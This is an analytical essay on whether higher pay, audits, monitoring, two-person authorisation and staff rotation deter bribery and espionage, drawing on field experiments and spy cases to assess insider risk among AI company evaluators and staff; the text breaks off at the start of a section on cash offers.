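*Can Corruption Be Studied in the Lab?* (Armantier and Boly, 2008) reports a bribery experiment run outside the laboratory. People hired in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, marked 20 spelling tests without being told that they were in an experiment. The eleventh paper came with a banknote and the message "Please, find few mistakes in my exam paper". The paper contained 20 mistakes, and anything over 15 was a fail. The ordinary wage for the half-day job was 5,000 CFA francs, about a sixth of the monthly minimum wage, but some graders received 7,000. The bribe was 1,000 francs. Students in a Montreal laboratory did the same job with the same 40 per cent difference in pay, but they knew they were in an experiment.

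Better-paid graders accepted the bribe less often in both cities, but those who accepted it were more likely to pass the paper. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all graders who took the bribe and passed the paper.

| | Montreal, ordinary pay | Montreal, higher pay | Ouagadougou, ordinary pay | Ouagadougou, higher pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the bribe | 67% | 48% | 48% | 37% |
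| Passed the paper, among those who accepted | 40% | 60% | 50% | 73% |
| Accepted and passed the paper | 27% | 29% | 24% | 27% |

So higher pay reduced the number of people who took bribes but did not reduce the number of successful bribes. In a later article, *A controlled field experiment on corruption* (Armantier and Boly, 2011), the researchers call the effect of higher wages ambiguous for this reason. An AI company would care most about the last row, because the damage occurs when a dangerous model passes its test, whether or not the evaluator has taken a bribe.

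Each column describes only 30 to 40 graders, and the fall in acceptance in either city alone could be due to chance. The effect of pay became statistically significant when Armantier and Boly combined the cities and controlled for age, religious observance and skill at grading. Some graders who took the bribe may have passed the paper through carelessness, since many who refused the bribe passed it too.

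Doubling the bribe raised acceptance in Ouagadougou from 48 to 69 per cent, but made no difference in Montreal. Graders who had taken the bribe marked the remaining nine papers less accurately. Armantier and Boly suspect that these graders preferred to look incompetent rather than corrupt. If a bribed evaluator did the same, a manager might notice only that the work had got worse.

*On the External Validity of Corruption Lab Experiments* (Boly, 2012) reports that corruption was almost identical among graders in Ouagadougou who knew they were in an experiment and those who did not. The way an employer presents pay can also matter. *On the effects of incentive framing on bribery* (Armantier and Boly, 2014) found that graders in Burkina Faso working under financially equivalent contracts were more corrupt when the contract combined bonuses and penalties.

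### Does a risk of detection explain the split?

Under Becker and Stigler's condition, a wage premium deters people only if they might get caught, so higher pay may have reduced bribery only in the experiments that included a risk of detection.

Van Veldhuizen tested this by repeating his game with 84 new participants and no risk of disqualification. In the later rounds, low-paid officials accepted 97 per cent of bribes and high-paid officials 79 per cent, so the effect of pay fell from 53 percentage points to 18. The difference in corrupt choices shrank to 4 points. Part of the change may be an artefact, because low-paid officials already accepted nearly every bribe when they risked disqualification, so their rate could hardly rise. But this cannot explain why the high-paid officials' acceptance rate more than doubled.

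Two newer experiments had no risk of detection, and their results conflict. In *A market for integrity* (2019, revised 2023), Soraperra, Köbis and colleagues studied teachers who demand bribes from students. Raising teachers' salaries had little or no effect on bribery. Bribery fell substantially when teachers earned a fee for each student they attracted, because students could avoid the greedy ones. Such fees would probably backfire in AI testing if developers chose their own evaluators, since a developer might prefer a lenient one.

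Barinas-Forero and Scartascini (2025), in *Wage Cuts, Social Distributional Preferences, and Political Corruption*, tested a pay cut on students in Bogotá. Contributors paid into a public fund, and 300 other students acted as administrators and decided how much of it to keep. Between the first and second rounds, half of the administrators lost 60 per cent of their wage. They then kept 77 per cent of the money, while those whose pay stayed the same kept 71 per cent. Nobody could catch or punish an administrator, so the pay cut did not weaken any deterrent.

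| Experiment | Difference in pay | Detection risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbink | Bystanders earn more or less than the official | 0.3% | Corrupt choices 36% and 34% |
| Van Veldhuizen, first sessions | Official earns the same as the briber or more | 0.3% | Acceptance falls from 91% to 38% |
| Van Veldhuizen, later sessions | The same | None | Acceptance falls from 97% to 79% |
| Azfar and Nelson | Higher pay for officials | Another player investigates | Less corruption |
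| Barr and colleagues | Wage tripled | Another player investigates | Theft falls by 30% |
| Armantier and Boly, Montreal | 40% higher | None | Acceptance falls from 67% to 48% |
| Armantier and Boly, Ouagadougou | 40% higher | None announced | Acceptance falls from 48% to 37% |
| Soraperra and colleagues | Higher salary | None | Little or no change |
| Barinas-Forero and Scartascini | 60% lower | None | Share taken rises from 71% to 77% |

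Whether an experiment included a risk of detection therefore explains some of the disagreement, but not all. Pay had its largest effect in an experiment with that risk, but it also made some difference in several experiments without it.

Even where taking a bribe carried a risk, fear of losing money can hardly explain why officials refused. Low-paid officials in van Veldhuizen's game earned 943 points on average and high-paid ones 1,420, so a 0.3 per cent chance of losing everything meant an expected loss of about 3 points for the low-paid and 4 for the high-paid. Almost all the bribes were bigger than that, so players who only weighed the bribe against the risk would have accepted nearly every offer at either wage.

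He suggests that the small risk signaled that taking the money was wrong. In a questionnaire after the game, high-paid officials rated how much the charity's loss had mattered to them at 4.95 out of 7 if they had faced a risk, and 3.48 if they had not. People may invent respectable reasons for a decision after making it. If he is right, visible checks on evaluators might help an AI company even if the checks rarely catch anyone, but only among well-paid staff, because the low-paid officials took the bribes anyway.

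Who officials compare themselves with may matter too. Van Veldhuizen's high-paid officials were better off than the person bribing them, whereas Abbink's officials started level with the briber in both conditions. A modest rise would still leave a British government red-teamer earning far less than the people whose models they test. Another explanation, from Boly, is that high wages work only when the employer has visibly chosen to pay them, presumably because staff then feel they owe something in return. That does not fit the Amsterdam results, which showed a large effect even though chance decided who earned more.

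### What the laboratory leaves out

The participants in Amsterdam earned between 14 and 24 euros. At worst, they could go home with only a 7-euro attendance fee, while an engineer caught selling model weights could lose their career and go to prison. Laboratory experiments therefore provide little evidence about deterrence through fear of dismissal. They mostly measure whether better pay makes people feel worse about cheating, and the deterrent effect at a real company could be much larger.

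Students may also be more corruptible than the professionals they stand in for. Boly describes an experiment in Indonesia in which public servants were significantly less willing to engage in corruption than students. In the exam experiment, older graders were less likely to accept the bribe.

The bribes were also tiny. The one in the exam paper was worth a tenth of a day's pay, and no experiment has offered subjects ten years' salary. The laboratory bribers could only send anonymous offers through a computer, whereas a foreign intelligence service could also befriend, deceive or threaten an official, which would make its offer harder to refuse.

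Victims in laboratory experiments are also certain to lose money, as Ahloy and colleagues (2024) point out, whereas a bribed official can often hope that no harm will follow. The results therefore probably understate how readily evaluators would take bribes. People accept fewer bribes when the harm to others is greater, according to *Externality and framing effects in a bribery experiment*, and an evaluator who passes a risky model can tell themselves that it will probably be safe.

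### Who applies when the pay is high

The Bogotá experiment also suggests how much an employer could gain by hiring altruistic people. Before the game, Barinas-Forero and Scartascini asked participants to choose how to divide money between themselves and a charity. Administrators who had chosen selfishly kept 84 per cent of the public fund in the first round, compared with 61 per cent for those who had chosen altruistically. That gap of 23 percentage points is almost four times the effect of the pay cut. The altruistic administrators also appeared to take more after the cut, however.

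The best evidence on who responds to an advertised salary comes from Mexico, where Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi studied a government recruitment drive for community development workers. For their 2013 article *Strengthening State Capabilities*, they randomly varied the advertised salary between 3,750 and 5,000 pesos a month across recruitment sites. The higher salary drew applicants who scored better on an intelligence test and had more desirable personality traits. These applicants were also at least as interested in public service as those at the other sites, which goes against the worry that higher pay attracts people who care less about it. People offered a job at the higher salary were also more likely to accept it.

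The Mexican study did not observe whether the recruits were honest once they had power. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang came closer in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017). They asked several hundred university students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, with more money for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but a student who reported mostly fives and sixes almost certainly had. Students with suspiciously high totals were more likely to want a government job. Among government nurses, high totals on the same task predicted fraudulent absence from work.

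Hanna and Wang also found that choosing the most able applicants would not have made the recruits more honest on average. This limits what an employer can conclude from the Mexican result, because a salary that attracts more able people does not necessarily attract more trustworthy ones. Their findings also raise doubts about the bribery game, because an explicit corruption game did not reliably predict which students wanted government jobs, although the dice task did.

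In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Denmark. Students who were honest in a similar dice task were more likely to want public-sector careers, while dishonest students cared more about money and preferred better-paid private jobs. Barfort and colleagues estimate that higher public salaries would attract more dishonest candidates. They relied on students' stated preferences and did not change any real salaries, so their estimate is weaker evidence than the Mexican experiment of what a pay rise would do.

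The results from India and Denmark are compatible if dishonest people choose the jobs where they can make the most money. An Indian government post can offer opportunities for bribes on top of the salary, while a Danish one offers mainly the salary, which is lower than in the private sector. That low salary keeps money-minded people away from Danish posts, and raising it would remove the deterrent. In India those people already apply, and a higher salary might attract honest candidates who could not live on the official wage alone.

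High pay can plausibly attract both more capable people and people who care more about money. Suppose 100 people apply for an evaluator's job, and ten of them would take a bribe. A higher salary brings in 50 more applicants, many of them excellent, but another ten of whom would take a bribe. The share of applicants who would take a bribe rises from 10 to 13 per cent. The employer also has more honest candidates to choose from, but this helps only if it can identify them, and tests of technical ability will not do that.

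AI oversight posts resemble the Danish public sector more than the Indian one, because they offer few routine opportunities for bribes and attract some people who care about safety for its own sake. A government institute that pays less than the companies may deter some people motivated mainly by money, but it may also lose able candidates. The effect is harder to predict at companies. Their evaluators could often earn similar amounts building models, so someone interested only in money has no particular reason to choose oversight work unless it pays more.

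## Audits and monitoring, with and without higher pay

Under the Becker and Stigler condition, higher pay deters bribery only if there is some chance of getting caught, so pay and detection are best tested together. Something close to such a test took place in Buenos Aires in 1996, when the city began checking what public hospitals paid for supplies. Purchasing officers' salaries stayed the same, but some earned much more than others relative to what they could have made elsewhere. Researchers in Indonesia and Romania have since measured what monitoring achieves without a pay rise.

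### The crackdown in Buenos Aires

The city's 33 hospitals each bought their own supplies through a purchasing office. A head of purchasing could overpay a supplier in return for a share of the excess. In September 1996 the city's health department started requiring hospitals to report the prices they paid for certain supplies. From October it sent the figures to all the hospitals and pointed out which had paid the most and the least for each item.

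Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, studied 544 prices for basic supplies of uniform quality, so a higher price did not mean a better product. During the first nine months of checks, prices were 14.6 per cent lower than before. They then rose, but from June to December 1997 they were still 9.7 per cent below their original level.

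Schargrodsky, Mera and Weinschelbaum (2000) pointed out in *Transparencia y rendición de cuentas en los hospitales públicos de América Latina* that prices began to fall before the department circulated any comparisons, so hospitals were not just learning from each other where to buy cheaply. Either the officers took fewer kickbacks or they bargained harder once someone was checking. Kickbacks could plausibly account for a fall of this size, since German exporters reported in a 1994 survey that they paid bribes of 10 to 15 per cent of the price to sell to Argentine state companies.

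Di Tella and Schargrodsky calculated each officer's wage premium by comparing the officer's wage with what someone with similar characteristics would earn elsewhere. They then estimated an equation of this form:

ln(price) = a × ln(quantity) + b × premium + terms for the product, hospital and period.

The premium is the difference between the logarithms of the two wages, and its effect b can differ between periods. The table converts the estimates into the effect of a 10 per cent higher wage.

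| Period | Likely intensity of checks | Average price compared with before | Further change where the officer's relative wage was 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1996 to May 1997 | Highest | 14.6% lower | 1.0% lower, not distinguishable from zero |
| June to December 1997 | Intermediate | 9.7% lower | 2.4% lower |

Pay appeared to make no difference in estimates that ignored the changes in monitoring. In the later period, however, only better-paid officers kept prices down. For an officer with no pay premium, estimated prices in late 1997 were about 3 per cent above their original level, a difference that could be due to chance. The lasting savings therefore seem to have come from officers who had a good salary to lose. The estimates also imply that such salaries were common, with the average officer earning roughly two-thirds more than similar people elsewhere.

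### How well the result fits the theory

Di Tella and Schargrodsky's results follow the pattern that the theory predicts, in which pay matters most at middling levels of detection.

But the evidence that pay mattered more in the later period is weak. The estimate for the first nine months is compatible with anything from a 3.2 per cent fall in prices to a 1.2 per cent rise. That range includes the 2.4 per cent fall found later, so pay may have mattered equally in both periods. Three years earlier, Schargrodsky and colleagues had found no overall effect of pay in the hospitals' data, so dividing the crackdown into periods was not a fresh test of the theory. And with only 33 hospitals, a few unusual officers could have influenced the result. Olken tells his students that the study is perhaps convincing but probably not the last word.

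Nobody measured how likely the officers thought they were to be punished. Savedoff (2008), in *The impact of information and accountability on hospital procurement corruption*, attributes the later rise in prices to officers noticing that the reports had no consequences. If they had concluded that punishment was impossible, pay should have had no effect in the period when its effect appeared largest. Savedoff's explanation is compatible with the apparent effect of pay only if officers came to see punishment as unlikely but still possible.

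The practical advice is less controversial. *Pay for honesty*, a brief from the Norwegian anti-corruption centre U4, draws on the hospital research to recommend combining better pay with audits and prosecution. It warns that raises are likely to fail where offenders go unpunished.

The hospital checks relied on comparing prices. A bottle of disinfectant should cost about the same everywhere, so a high price stands out. An AI company could make similar comparisons by having two evaluators test the same model separately, or by occasionally giving evaluators a model it already knows has a dangerous ability and seeing whether they report it. Either method would make it easier to detect when an evaluator deliberately overlooks a danger, though the employer would still have to distinguish dishonesty from poor work.

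### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

The best evidence on audits alone comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), a randomised experiment in 608 Javanese villages that were each about to build a gravel road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. Villages normally had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. In randomly selected areas, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

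To find out how much money had disappeared, Olken sent engineers to dig ten sample holes in each road and estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other members of his team asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, so he also built four short test roads to learn how much to allow for these losses.

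In villages with the usual low chance of an audit, 27.7 per cent of spending on the main road was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent in villages where an audit was certain. Most other estimates of the reduction were also eight or nine percentage points, but one was only five and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The engineers had finished measuring before the final audits took place, and villages that had already had an audit during construction did no better than the others. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than any correction the auditors ordered.

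About a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. Villages that scored badly on the auditors' administrative checklist also had more money missing, so the auditors were not simply corrupt. They found something wrong in 90 per cent of the villages, but most of it was careless procedure, such as missing receipts or a purchase without written bids, which rarely proves theft. In the Becker and Stigler condition, deterrence depends on the chance of punishment, which was far lower than the 100 per cent chance of an audit.

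An AI company would find it just as hard to prove that an evaluator skipped a test deliberately. Complete logs would help only if someone reviewed them and the company had clear rules about which tests staff must run.

Audits worked best in villages whose head faced re-election within two years, where Olken estimates that audits left only 6 per cent of spending missing. A village head who loses an election loses future income and status, much as a dismissed employee loses a wage premium. The experiment did not change anyone's pay, but this result supports the idea that detection works better on people with more to lose.

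Olken also tested monitoring by ordinary villagers. In some villages, he had hundreds of invitations distributed for the meetings about project spending, which raised attendance by about 40 per cent. Theft of wages fell, but total missing spending barely changed. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their own wages, while the loss from missing gravel was shared by the whole village. Simply asking AI staff to monitor each other may have the same weakness, since reporting a colleague is unpleasant for the person reporting, while the benefit goes to the whole company or the public.

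### Cameras in Romanian exam rooms

The Romanian government used threats of punishment and cameras to fight the exam fraud that followed its 2010 pay cut. From 2011, teachers who took bribes risked dismissal and prison, and students caught cheating could not retake the exam for at least a year. The previous year's prosecutions made these threats believable. The education ministry also recommended cameras in exam rooms. Of the 42 counties, 25 installed them in 2011, and the other 17 followed in 2012, when cameras became compulsory.

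*Fighting Corruption in Education* (Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, 2017) used this difference in timing to estimate the effect of the cameras, with results for 731,505 students from 2009 to 2012. The average mark in written Romanian fell from 7.02 in 2010 to 6.15 in 2011. Cameras caused about 0.35 points, or 40 per cent, of that fall, and lowered the pass rate for the whole exam by 9.5 percentage points. Marks did not fall in an oral exam that covered the same material but no longer counted towards the result, so students had probably not become worse at Romanian.

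The rest of the fall in marks occurred in counties both with and without cameras, and Borcan and colleagues attribute much of it to the threats. They are cautious because the threats applied everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group. Even in counties without cameras, staff may have expected closer monitoring. The counties also chose when to install cameras, and those that waited had more poor students, so the estimate of the cameras' effect depends on how well the researchers adjusted for such differences.

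Moldova introduced similar measures one at a time. Its pass rate fell from over 90 per cent to 88.3 per cent in 2012, when it used only threats, and then to 68.3 per cent in 2013, when cameras became compulsory. Borcan and colleagues conclude that monitoring and punishment work best together, but note that Moldova's threats were less believable than Romania's because no comparable wave of trials had preceded them.

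Neither country made the exam honest by raising teachers' pay. However, cameras catch only visible acts, such as passing round answers. A camera at an AI evaluator's desk would show the evaluator typing, but not whether they had agreed to leave out a test.

### Misconduct that moves out of sight

Monitoring one kind of misconduct can encourage another. The Indonesian auditors checked accounts and roads but not who got the construction jobs. In audited villages, relatives of village officials became 8 percentage points more likely to work on the project, and relatives of the person running it became 14 points more likely. Overall, about 30 per cent of households had paid work on it. Olken thinks favouritism is a more likely explanation than officials trusting their relatives to work hard, partly because relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid jobs, but he calls the evidence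 suggestive.

In Romania, a class could pool money to bribe exam invigilators to let everyone copy, or a family could pay privately to have one student's paper altered afterwards. Cameras could stop only the copying, and they lowered the pass rate by 14.3 percentage points for poor students and 8.1 for others. Borcan and colleagues think poor students lost most because they had benefited from collective bribes without necessarily contributing. The researchers also think some teachers probably switched to private bribes, which poor families could not afford, but they have no direct evidence of this.

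The same problem may explain a result from Brazil, where the government audits how randomly selected municipalities spend federal money. *Playing Whac-A-Mole in the Fight against Corruption* (Lauletta, Ruzzier and Rossi, 2021) found that audited municipalities employed more people to provide the same water service. Jobs for supporters or relatives could account for the extra staff.

Staff can also learn to exploit the rules of a monitoring system. Olken's lecture describes an Indian scheme that tied nurses' pay to attendance. The scheme worked at first, but the nurses gradually undermined it by obtaining excused absences. The hospitals in the Buenos Aires survey paid an attendance bonus that depended only on days, not hours. Doctors there estimated that their colleagues missed 4.5 per cent of working days but 14.5 per cent of the hours on days when they turned up.

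The most obvious way to evade monitoring at an AI company is to leak information in conversation instead of copying files. If copying model weights becomes too risky, a briber can ask an employee to explain a training method over dinner, which leaves no trace in a log. Watching engineers carefully may also push bribers towards contractors. This is a reason to monitor more broadly, but a company can tolerate some of this shift if what people can still sell is less dangerous.

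### When monitoring weakens honesty

Some people refuse bribes because they think bribery is wrong, and treating them as suspects could weaken that motive. Economists call this crowding out. Günther Schulze and Björn Frank tested for it in *Deterrence versus Intrinsic Motivation* (2003) by asking students to choose a plumber for a student film club. The more a plumber charged the club, the larger the bribe for the student. Only some students risked being caught. They found that this risk discouraged large bribes but also reduced the number of students who refused to take any. They concluded that monitoring could either reduce or increase corruption overall.

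Suppose that 20 out of 100 evaluators would take a certain bribe if nobody monitored them. New checks deter ten of these, but they also offend the other 80, and four of those become willing to take the bribe. The number who would take it falls from 20 to 14. A manager who counted only the ten deterred evaluators would overestimate the benefit. If 12 of the 80 became willing instead of four, the checks would raise the number to 22.

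A later field experiment also found that monitoring can backfire. For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2016), Michèle Belot and Marina Schröder hired students to identify the origins of euro coins. Checking for mistakes improved the work only when the penalties were harsh, but it made the students less punctual under both harsh and mild penalties. They seem to have arrived late in retaliation for being distrusted. About one in ten stole coins, and monitoring did not change this.

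Removing checks can also encourage misconduct. Borcan and colleagues cite a 2002 field experiment by Daniel Nagin and others, in which employees shirked more when they could see that their employer was monitoring less. Contrary to efficiency-wage theory, employees with good job options elsewhere responded no more strongly than the rest. In van Veldhuizen's laboratory game, a tiny risk of disqualification seemed to strengthen the conscience of well-paid players.

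Crowding out is a reason to design checks carefully rather than abandon them. An employer would probably cause less offence by checking everyone, including senior managers, than by singling out people it suspects. It can also explain that checks protect honest staff from suspicion and from outsiders who might pressure them. Crowding out is most dangerous for work that nobody can monitor well, such as an evaluator's search for hidden problems, because the employer depends on people who would do that work honestly without being checked.

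### Requiring two people

An employer can also make bribery harder through two-person authorisation, which requires two employees to approve an action such as copying model weights. Suppose four in five staff would refuse a bribe and report it. An offer to one person would then succeed 20 per cent of the time, but a briber who needs two people would succeed only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), provided their choices are independent.

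The two employees' choices may not be independent. The first recruit may know which colleague is in debt and recruit that person, or may manage the second employee. Both may resent the same pay cut, believe that the company is dangerous, or have relatives whom the same government can threaten. If the second employee accepts half the time after the first has accepted, the chance of success rises from 4 to 10 per cent. If the second always follows the first, the chance is 20 per cent, the same as with one employee, and the rule adds no protection.

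A briber may not have to corrupt the second approver, because someone who approves 30 requests a day may stop reading them. An employer can reduce the risks of bribery and inattention by choosing the second approver at random from another team and by sometimes submitting requests that a careful person should reject.

Two-person rules also work better for actions than for omissions. A lab can require two people to approve copying weights, but an evaluator can overlook a danger without anyone's approval. The equivalent protection for evaluations is to have two people run the tests without seeing each other's results, so that anyone who wants to hide a problem has to bribe both.

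### Limiting access and rotating staff

The 4 per cent figure assumes that the briber has only one pair to try and that anyone who refuses reports the offer. If people refuse but don't report it, the briber can keep asking others. The table shows the chance that a group contains at least two people who would accept, if each member has an independent 20 per cent chance of accepting and any two members can approve a request together.

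| People with access | Briber needs one person | Briber needs two people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 4% |
| 4 | 59% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 62% |
| 20 | 99% | 93% |

With 20 people who stay silent, a two-person rule offers very little protection against a patient briber. Cutting the group from 20 to four reduces the briber's chance of success from 93 to 18 per cent, without raising anyone's pay. Limiting access can also reduce what each person could sell. If a red-teamer knows half as many secrets and attracts half as large a bribe, the pay premium needed to deter bribery also halves. However, limiting access slows work, since researchers often need to see what their colleagues are doing.

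Rotation moves people between posts so that they do not deal with the same outsiders for long. This helps when bribery depends on trust built up over time, as it did between the fixed pairs in Abbink's laboratory game. For *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (2004), Abbink later gave players new partners each round, and both bribes and corrupt choices fell significantly. A company could rotate which evaluators test a particular developer's models. Rotation offers less protection against a single theft, which needs no long relationship, and it sacrifices some expertise. Staff who have to leave the employer instead of changing posts also have less future pay to lose.

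### Rewards for reporting an offer

Staff can refuse a bribe without reporting it, which leaves the briber free to approach someone else. An employer can pay them to come forward. If an honest employee receives a reward r for reporting an offer, the condition for honesty becomes

w + r ≥ pv + (1 − p)(w + b),

which rearranges to

w − v ≥ (b(1 − p) − r)/p.

With a $50,000 bribe and a 5 per cent chance of detection, the required premium was $950,000. A $10,000 reward for reporting the offer lowers it to $750,000, and a $47,500 reward removes the need for a premium. Each dollar of reward replaces $20 of premium, because an employee who takes the bribe always gives up the reward but loses the premium only if caught. The employer also pays the reward only when someone reports an offer, whereas it pays the premium to every employee every year.

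A reward for reporting a bribe offer could not practically outbid a state offering $10 million, and large rewards would tempt employees to stage offers with a friend. A modest reward could still help by making reporting routine. It would matter most to people who intend to refuse but dislike the trouble of reporting, or who are not sure that a strange consulting offer counts as a bribe. The employer should also protect people who report late, because someone who has already accepted a small favour is open to blackmail and may keep cooperating if confessing would get them fired.

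Employers can also send staff fake bribe offers to see who reports them. If one offer in five is a test, someone who accepts an offer has at least a 20 per cent chance of being caught, even if the company never discovers a real bribe. But fake offers are the kind of monitoring most likely to offend honest staff. Outside auditors need similar scrutiny, particularly when the firm they check pays them, as happened with auditors of polluting plants in India.

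### What AI companies describe

AI companies say they have adopted some of these measures. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Such limits give security staff time to respond. At 10 gigabytes a day, for example, copying a terabyte would take 100 days. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, also lists access restrictions among the security measures for its more capable models. Anthropic's advertisement for an insider-risk investigator suggests that the company monitors employees' behaviour as well as their permissions.

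The security standard Anthropic promised in 2025 was meant to stop most attackers, but it did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, including through a compromised insider. These are the bribers with the largest budgets, and the ones high pay is least able to deter. In October 2026, after an alleged attempt to make secret recordings in a case involving OpenAI, researchers said AI companies needed tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*).

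The published measures mostly protect model weights and other secrets. They do less to stop an evaluator who is bribed to overlook a danger, because that person does not need to copy or remove anything. The published information also omits how often the checks catch violations, so outsiders cannot estimate the chance of detection, and the value of a wage premium depends on that chance. Companies have good reason to hide the details from attackers, but they could tell their own staff how many violations they have caught and what happened to the people responsible, since checks deter only people who expect them to work.

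## Case records: insiders in well-paid or security-cleared jobs

Real cases are better evidence than laboratory games about what can tempt people who have a career to lose. They include a CIA officer in debt, a Twitter manager who took money from a Saudi official and a Google engineer who wanted to run his own company. Higher pay might have stopped some of these people, but others wanted things they could not get from a salary.

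### Americans who spied

The fullest record comes from PERSEREC, a research centre of the American defence department that keeps a database of Americans who spied against their country. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses the 209 people in the database. Courts convicted most of them of spying or a related offence. Others fled abroad, died before trial or received immunity.

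Coders judged each person's motives from press reports, books and other public sources. The table counts people by their strongest motive and by when they began spying.

| Strongest motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Grievance, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
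| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

Money was the strongest motive for 102 of the 209 people, just under half. Its share rose from 44 per cent in the earliest group to 63 per cent in the 1980s, then fell to 37 per cent. Divided loyalties, meaning putting another country or cause ahead of the United States, became almost as common a motive as money after 1990.

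Money looks more important if we also count people for whom it was a secondary motive. It played some part for 37 of the 67 most recent spies, or 55 per cent, but was the only motive for just seven of them. Herbig's summary gives 28 per cent for the same group because it divides by the total number of motives, and many people had several. Grievance played some part for 20 of the 67. An employer can influence both motives through pay, but a raise does little for someone whose complaint is about a boss or a missed promotion.

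The decline of money as a motive may partly reflect changes in whom the authorities prosecuted. In the two earlier groups, about 95 per cent of the cases were classic espionage, in which someone passes or tries to pass government secrets to a foreign state. After 1990 the share was 78 per cent, and more of the cases involved leaks, illegal exports or unregistered work for a foreign government. The numbers are also so small that a few dozen new cases can change which motive is most common. According to The Washington Times (2008), Herbig's previous report covered 37 people who had spied since 1990, of whom 17 acted mainly from ideology or allegiance and ten mainly for money. By 2017 the database covered 67 people over a slightly longer period, and money was narrowly ahead.

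Most spies earned very little from spying. Herbig had payment figures for 172 people, of whom 94 received nothing. Investigators intercepted about half of those 94 before they could deliver anything, and another quarter acted for a cause and did not ask for money. Only 18 of the 172 received $100,000 or more, and only four received at least $1 million.

Many of these people risked years in prison for sums well below the budgets that RAND gives for intelligence operations. Presumably they thought nobody would catch them, in which case a moderate raise would have made little difference, or the money mattered to them for reasons other than its size. The small sums may therefore be weaker evidence for high pay than they seem.

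About 60 per cent of the recent spies volunteered, most often by contacting a foreign embassy. Family or friends, rather than an intelligence service, recruited 40 per cent of the rest. An AI company that only trains its staff to recognise approaches from suspicious strangers would therefore miss many of the likely routes.

### What is missing from the records

These counts are not enough to work out whether well-paid people spy less often, because they leave out the people at each salary who held similar jobs and did not spy. Suppose an agency's files contain nine spies on ordinary salaries and one on a high salary. If the agency employs 9,000 people on ordinary salaries and 1,000 on high ones, both groups spied at the same rate, one in 1,000. If it employs only 200 people on high salaries, the well-paid group spied at five times the rate of the other group.

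The files also leave out spies nobody has caught or publicly identified, and Herbig has no doubt that some exist. If better-paid people are more careful, or their colleagues are less willing to suspect them, the files will make high pay look more effective than it is.

The records also omit refusals, which creates the opposite bias. If someone turns down an approach because they are comfortably paid and never reports it, no database records the refusal. Recruiters choose whom to approach, too. Senior staff have more valuable secrets and may receive more offers, so a high number of senior spies could reflect that extra targeting rather than weaker resistance.

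A better study would compare each known spy with several colleagues who had the same job and access but are not known to have spied, a design medical researchers use for rare diseases. It could show whether spies owed more than their colleagues, or earned less relative to what they could have earned elsewhere, though it would still miss undetected spies.

Individual cases can't fill these gaps, but they often contain enough detail to judge whether higher pay could have competed with what the person wanted.

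### Aldrich Ames: low pay or debt?

Aldrich Ames was a CIA officer who worked on counterintelligence against the Soviet Union. Moscow paid him $2.5 million for secrets between 1985 and his arrest in 1994, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and his betrayals led to the execution of several Western agents. He died in prison in January 2026. At his sentencing, he said his motive was "money to pay debts", according to PBS's obituary.

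Ames's debts were modest. When he separated from his first wife, he agreed to pay $33,350 in credit-card and other bills and to give her $12,600 in instalments, about $46,000 in total. He took on new loans after his future second wife moved in with him. In April 1985 he left a letter at the Soviet embassy asking for $50,000. He later admitted that his situation had not been truly desperate.

Ames was not badly paid, either. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* puts his salary at just under $70,000 a year by the time his spending should have attracted attention, about twice the income of a typical American household. His problem in 1985 was debt he could not comfortably repay, which can happen at any salary. A raise of $10,000 a year would have taken more than four years to cover the $46,000 he owed, even without tax. An emergency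 loan from the CIA would have covered it at once and cost far less than raising pay for everyone in his grade.

Debt also explains only Ames's first sale, which he had planned as a single sale of information he considered almost worthless. In June 1985, a month after receiving the $50,000, he gave the Soviets the identities of more than ten important CIA and FBI sources without any promise of further payment, partly because some of those sources could have exposed him. Later that year the Soviets told him they had set aside another $2 million. Over nine years he received an average of about $280,000 a year, four times his salary. The CIA could not have matched that amount for every officer with similar access.

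Ames also saw the money as a sign of success. In an interview that Herbig quotes, he explained that it "said Rick Ames was not a failure". His superiors had judged him unsuited to the work he had trained for, recruiting agents abroad, and he was last promoted in 1982. Someone who measures success by wealth may feel like a failure on any salary if his colleagues have more.

Better checks seem more likely than better pay to have stopped Ames. He had last taken a lie-detector test in 1976, and he said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face another the following year. The CIA no longer inspected packages that employees took out of the building, so he was able to carry out several pounds of documents in plastic bags. He later paid cash for a house in Arlington, and colleagues accepted his story that his wife came from a wealthy family. Sudden wealth would be even less noticeable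 at a company where engineers routinely sell stock and buy expensive houses, so high pay can make a traditional warning sign less useful.

### Offers of cash

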